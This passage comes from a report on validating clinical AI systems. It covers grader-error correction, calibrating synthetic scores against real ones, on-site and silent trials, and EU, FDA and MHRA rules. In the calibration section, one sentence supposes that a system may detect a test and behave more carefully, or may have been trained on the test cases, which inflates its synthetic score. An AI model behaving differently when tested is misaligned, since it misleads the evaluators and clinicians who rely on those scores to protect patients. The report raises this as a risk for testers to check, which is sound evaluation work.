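Rare failures remain a problem. *PERRY* (2025) describes the estimate as asymptotically normal, meaning it follows a bell curve if the samples are large enough. If a failure is very rare, the grader and the clinicians might agree on all 400 notes, and the formula would then give a correction of zero and a misleadingly small margin of error. By the 3/$n$ rule, the grader could still be missing failures in up to 0.75% of notes.

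The clinicians' verdicts are also the standard for the whole estimate. If the clinicians miss an error because the chart doesn't mention it, the correction will not account for it.

### Why the correction does not work on synthetic notes

All 10,400 notes in the example are real. Suppose the hospital had instead used 10,000 synthetic notes for the large sample, and the grader had flagged 1.0% of them. Adding the same correction of 2.0 points would give 3.0%, half the estimate from real notes. The correction measures the grader's mistakes on real notes, so it can't account for any difference in how the assistant behaves on synthetic notes, or for faxed scans that the synthetic set leaves out. Reweighting could correct a known difference in the mix of note types, but it is a separate step that requires its own assumptions.

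The method still reduces the need for synthetic notes, because most of the real notes need no answer key. The hospital needs permission to run the assistant and the grader on 10,000 real charts, but clinicians have to read only 400.

Simulated survey answers are a partial exception. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* applies the same approach to surveys, replacing the grader's verdicts with a language model's simulated answers. A hospital could have a model predict how each of 10,000 real patients would answer questions about their discharge summaries, then ask 400 other patients and use their answers to correct the predictions. This works because the predictions are for a random sample of real patients. If the hospital invented the patients too, the correction would fail for the same reason as with synthetic notes.

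### Calibration across systems

A tester who has scored several systems on both synthetic and real records can use the relationship between the scores to forecast how a new system will do. This has four steps:

1. Score the existing systems on the same synthetic test and the same real sample.
2. Fit a line that relates the real scores to the synthetic ones.
3. Score the new system on the synthetic test and read its expected real score off the line.
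4. Give a range around the forecast that allows for how far the earlier systems fell from the line.

The seven language models that Hart and Bergamaschi tested on pathology reports provide an example. The best line for them is

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{real}) = -1.28 + 1.23\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{synthetic})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve. For a synthetic score of 94%, it gives the earlier forecast of about 74%, with a 95% range of 70% to 77%. That is narrow for a line based on seven models, and much more useful than the raw synthetic score, which is 20 points too high.

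New models are often better than all the earlier ones, so the tester has to extend the line beyond the data. For a model that found 99.5% of the facts in the synthetic cases, the line predicts 97% on real reports. But the best of the seven models found only 97.8% in the synthetic cases, so nobody has checked whether the line is still accurate at 99.5%.

The forecast can be badly wrong if the new system is unlike the earlier ones, because the line describes only how those systems responded to the differences between synthetic and real records. At Vanderbilt, for example, a tester who had seen only de-identifiers trained on real records would have greatly overestimated how well the version trained on surrogates finds real identifiers.

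A new system might also depart from the line because its developer trained it on the test cases, because a model related to it wrote them, or because it detects the test and behaves more carefully. Each of these can raise its synthetic score without improving its work on real records. The line itself may be different at another hospital, since all the real scores came from the original one.

The tester can check for such problems by running the new system on a few real records. If the line predicts failures in 5% of notes and the system fails on eight out of 50, the forecast is almost certainly too low, because a true rate of 5% would produce eight or more failures only about 0.3% of the time. A good result on 50 notes is much less informative, since three failures would fit the forecast but also a true rate as high as about 17%.

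Calibration takes more work than it may seem, because clinicians have to grade every system's output. Testing seven systems on 400 notes produces 2,800 summaries to read, almost as many as it takes to show that one system's failure rate is below 0.1%. The work is easier to justify for a regulator or a group of hospitals that expects to test many similar products.

### Testing where the records are

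Privacy rules often restrict moving records, so a hospital can bring the AI system to the records instead. The tester installs the system on the hospital's servers, or in a secure environment where approved researchers can work with the data but not copy it out. A fixed program runs the test there, and only the totals leave. Someone still has to check the totals, because a result such as "one failure among patients over 90 with HIV" could identify a person.

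This has become practical for large language models. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that runs on a Belgian university hospital's servers and works inside its record system. The assistant uses Qwen3-235B, a large model anyone can download, and looks up information in patients' charts, local guidelines and the medical literature. In a one-month pilot, 28 physicians had 482 conversations with it, and 64% of the physicians used it every day. They mostly asked for summaries, information from the chart and draft notes.

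The pilot measured how much physicians used the assistant, not how often it made dangerous mistakes. But a hospital that can run such a model on live charts could also run a safety test on those charts without sending any records to the developer. If a developer won't release its model, the hospital would need a protected connection to the developer's computers to test it, and would have to trust the developer not to keep the data.

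Several hospitals can run the same test program and combine their totals. If five hospitals each check 600 notes and find no failures, their combined 3,000 notes are enough to rule out a failure rate above 0.1% across the group. Each hospital alone can rule out only rates above 0.5%, so a problem that occurs at just one of them, such as an unusual way of recording allergies, could still cause failures there at several times the 0.1% limit.

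### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the system receives each current patient's record as it stands at that moment, and the hospital stores the system's answer where clinicians can't see it. Later, the hospital compares the stored answers with what happened to the patients or with clinicians' own judgments.

Great Ormond Street Hospital in London did this with a model that predicts how long children with heart conditions will stay in hospital. According to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, the model made a prediction at each of 1,052 admissions between January and June 2024. The team calculated the model's performance for each month, so they could have detected a gradual decline that a single average would hide.

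A silent trial uses the hospital's actual mix of patients, including cases the designers of synthetic records did not think of. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* adds that it captures variations in equipment and workflow that older data may lack. Unlike a replay, it doesn't require reconstructing old charts, and later test results can't leak into the input. Nobody acts on the predictions, so they can't change the outcomes. If doctors did respond to a sepsis warning by giving antibiotics early, the patient might never develop sepsis, and a correct warning would look like a false alarm.

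The main drawback is the time it takes. At the London trial's rate of admissions, it would take about 17 months to reach 3,000. The wait is even longer when outcomes are slow to appear. *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* describes a model in Amsterdam that runs silently every morning on all cardiology outpatients with appointments that day. It predicts whether each patient will die or have an unplanned hospital stay within two years, so the hospital must wait two years to find out whether a morning's predictions were right. The study's performance figures come from older records, not from the silent run.

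Some researchers also use old records in studies they call "shadow mode", another name for silent testing. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* compared a model's choices with clinicians' choices in 493 past admissions. The model followed a set of prescribing rules more closely than the clinicians did and chose unnecessarily broad antibiotics less often. This result is more relevant to a hospital than one on vignettes, because the patients were real. But the researchers did not examine patient outcomes, and they warn that the result is not evidence of safety. They recommend a silent trial on current patients next.

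A silent trial can reveal a system's harmful advice, but even a perfect one can't show how often clinicians will accept that advice or use the good advice. The Kenyan study could measure both because the clinics were already using the adviser. Of the 115 records with harmful recommendations, 67 still contained them in the final version. In 118 records, the adviser led clinicians to eliminate a risk in their own initial notes.

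In a silent trial, unlike a synthetic test, the hidden output may correctly warn that a real patient is about to get the wrong drug, and someone may then have a duty to intervene. Before the trial, the hospital should decide who can see urgent warnings and what they should do about them. It should count cases with such warnings separately.

McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence, in context* that hospitals need evidence of how well an AI system works locally before they use it. McCradden leads CANAIRI, an international project developing guidance for silent trials. She says in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* that the project would like these trials to become mandatory when hospitals adopt AI tools. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, part of the same project, found that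 silent trials have received less attention than laboratory development and formal clinical studies.

### What regulators accept

Under EU law, developers should try synthetic data before they use sensitive personal data to look for bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added Article 4a to the EU AI Act in July 2026. The article lets the provider of a high-risk AI system process sensitive data, such as health records, to detect and correct bias. One condition is that the provider can't do this effectively with other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data". The provider must also record why other data wouldn't have been enough.

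Evidence about how well synthetic results carry over to real data can therefore decide whether a developer may use real records. A developer could justify using them by pointing to subgroup errors like those Kuo and colleagues found, but would have a weaker case if its synthetic data had reproduced the subgroups well. Article 4a also forbids the provider from giving other parties access to the data, which is another reason to test inside the institution that holds the records.

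The new article replaces Article 10(5), which applied only to providers of high-risk systems. It extends the permission to organizations that use those systems, such as hospitals, and to providers and users of other AI. But it covers only work on bias, so a hospital that wants to measure how often an assistant omits allergies needs another legal basis under data protection law.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act still requires test data for high-risk systems to be relevant and sufficiently representative for their purpose, and it does not rule out synthetic data. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the high-risk obligations for uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency patient triage, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026.

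In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI in medical devices. The FDA asks companies that submit synthetic data to explain in full how they made the data and why the data suit their purpose. The draft sets no minimum level of fidelity and no limit on the share of evidence that can be synthetic. It is more demanding about test data in general, which should usually come from sites other than those where the company developed the model. The FDA suggests that at least three clinical sites in different parts of the US may be appropriate. A company that tested only on records from a generator trained at one hospital would struggle to meet that standard.

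The guidance is not binding, and it was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finishing it a priority for the coming year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Michelle Tarver, who heads the agency's device center, has said companies should validate AI in the population that will use it, according to MedTech Dive.

The FDA has so far published only a discussion paper on generative AI, in August 2026. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* (2026) describes the paper's main idea as a "competency assessment" modeled on the training of physicians. A product would first go through benchmark tests outside the clinic, which could include invented cases, and then a clinical confirmation. Synthetic tests would have an official role but would not be sufficient on their own. But the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, as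 *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out, and the FDA may change or drop the idea.

*Synthetic data for development of AI as a medical device* (Reich, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed advice on synthetic data. It sets out the views of an expert group that the MHRA, Britain's medicines and devices regulator, convened with the PHG Foundation, a health policy institute. It is not official MHRA guidance. The group advises that in most cases evidence should not be purely synthetic, and that developers should generally rely less on synthetic data as the risk of a device increases.

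Reich and colleagues distinguish four levels of reliance on synthetic data. At the lowest level, a developer adds synthetic data to a large set of real data. At the second, the developer combines synthetic data with expert knowledge to fill gaps in the real data. At the third, the developer uses a generator to enlarge a limited real dataset. At the highest, the developer relies mainly on synthetic data, with no further real evidence. The more a developer relies on synthetic data before approval, the more important it is to collect real data afterwards.

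The group approves of using synthetic data to test rare or extreme cases. It recommends putting fidelity ahead of privacy measures such as added noise, and protecting privacy by limiting who can see the data. This approach suits safety tests, which need the records of unusual patients that privacy measures can remove, but it makes the data harder to share.

The British advice deals mainly with data in tables and doesn't cover synthetic free text, so it doesn't directly address AI scribes, chart summaries or de-identifiers for clinical notes. The MHRA has been exploring how to regulate language models through its AI Airlock, a program in which developers try out regulatory approaches on actual products. *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* (Templeman-Coleman, 2026) describes how NHS England took one of its own language model tools through the program.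 At a conference in October 2026, FDA and MHRA officials were still discussing how to design rules that better suit generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.
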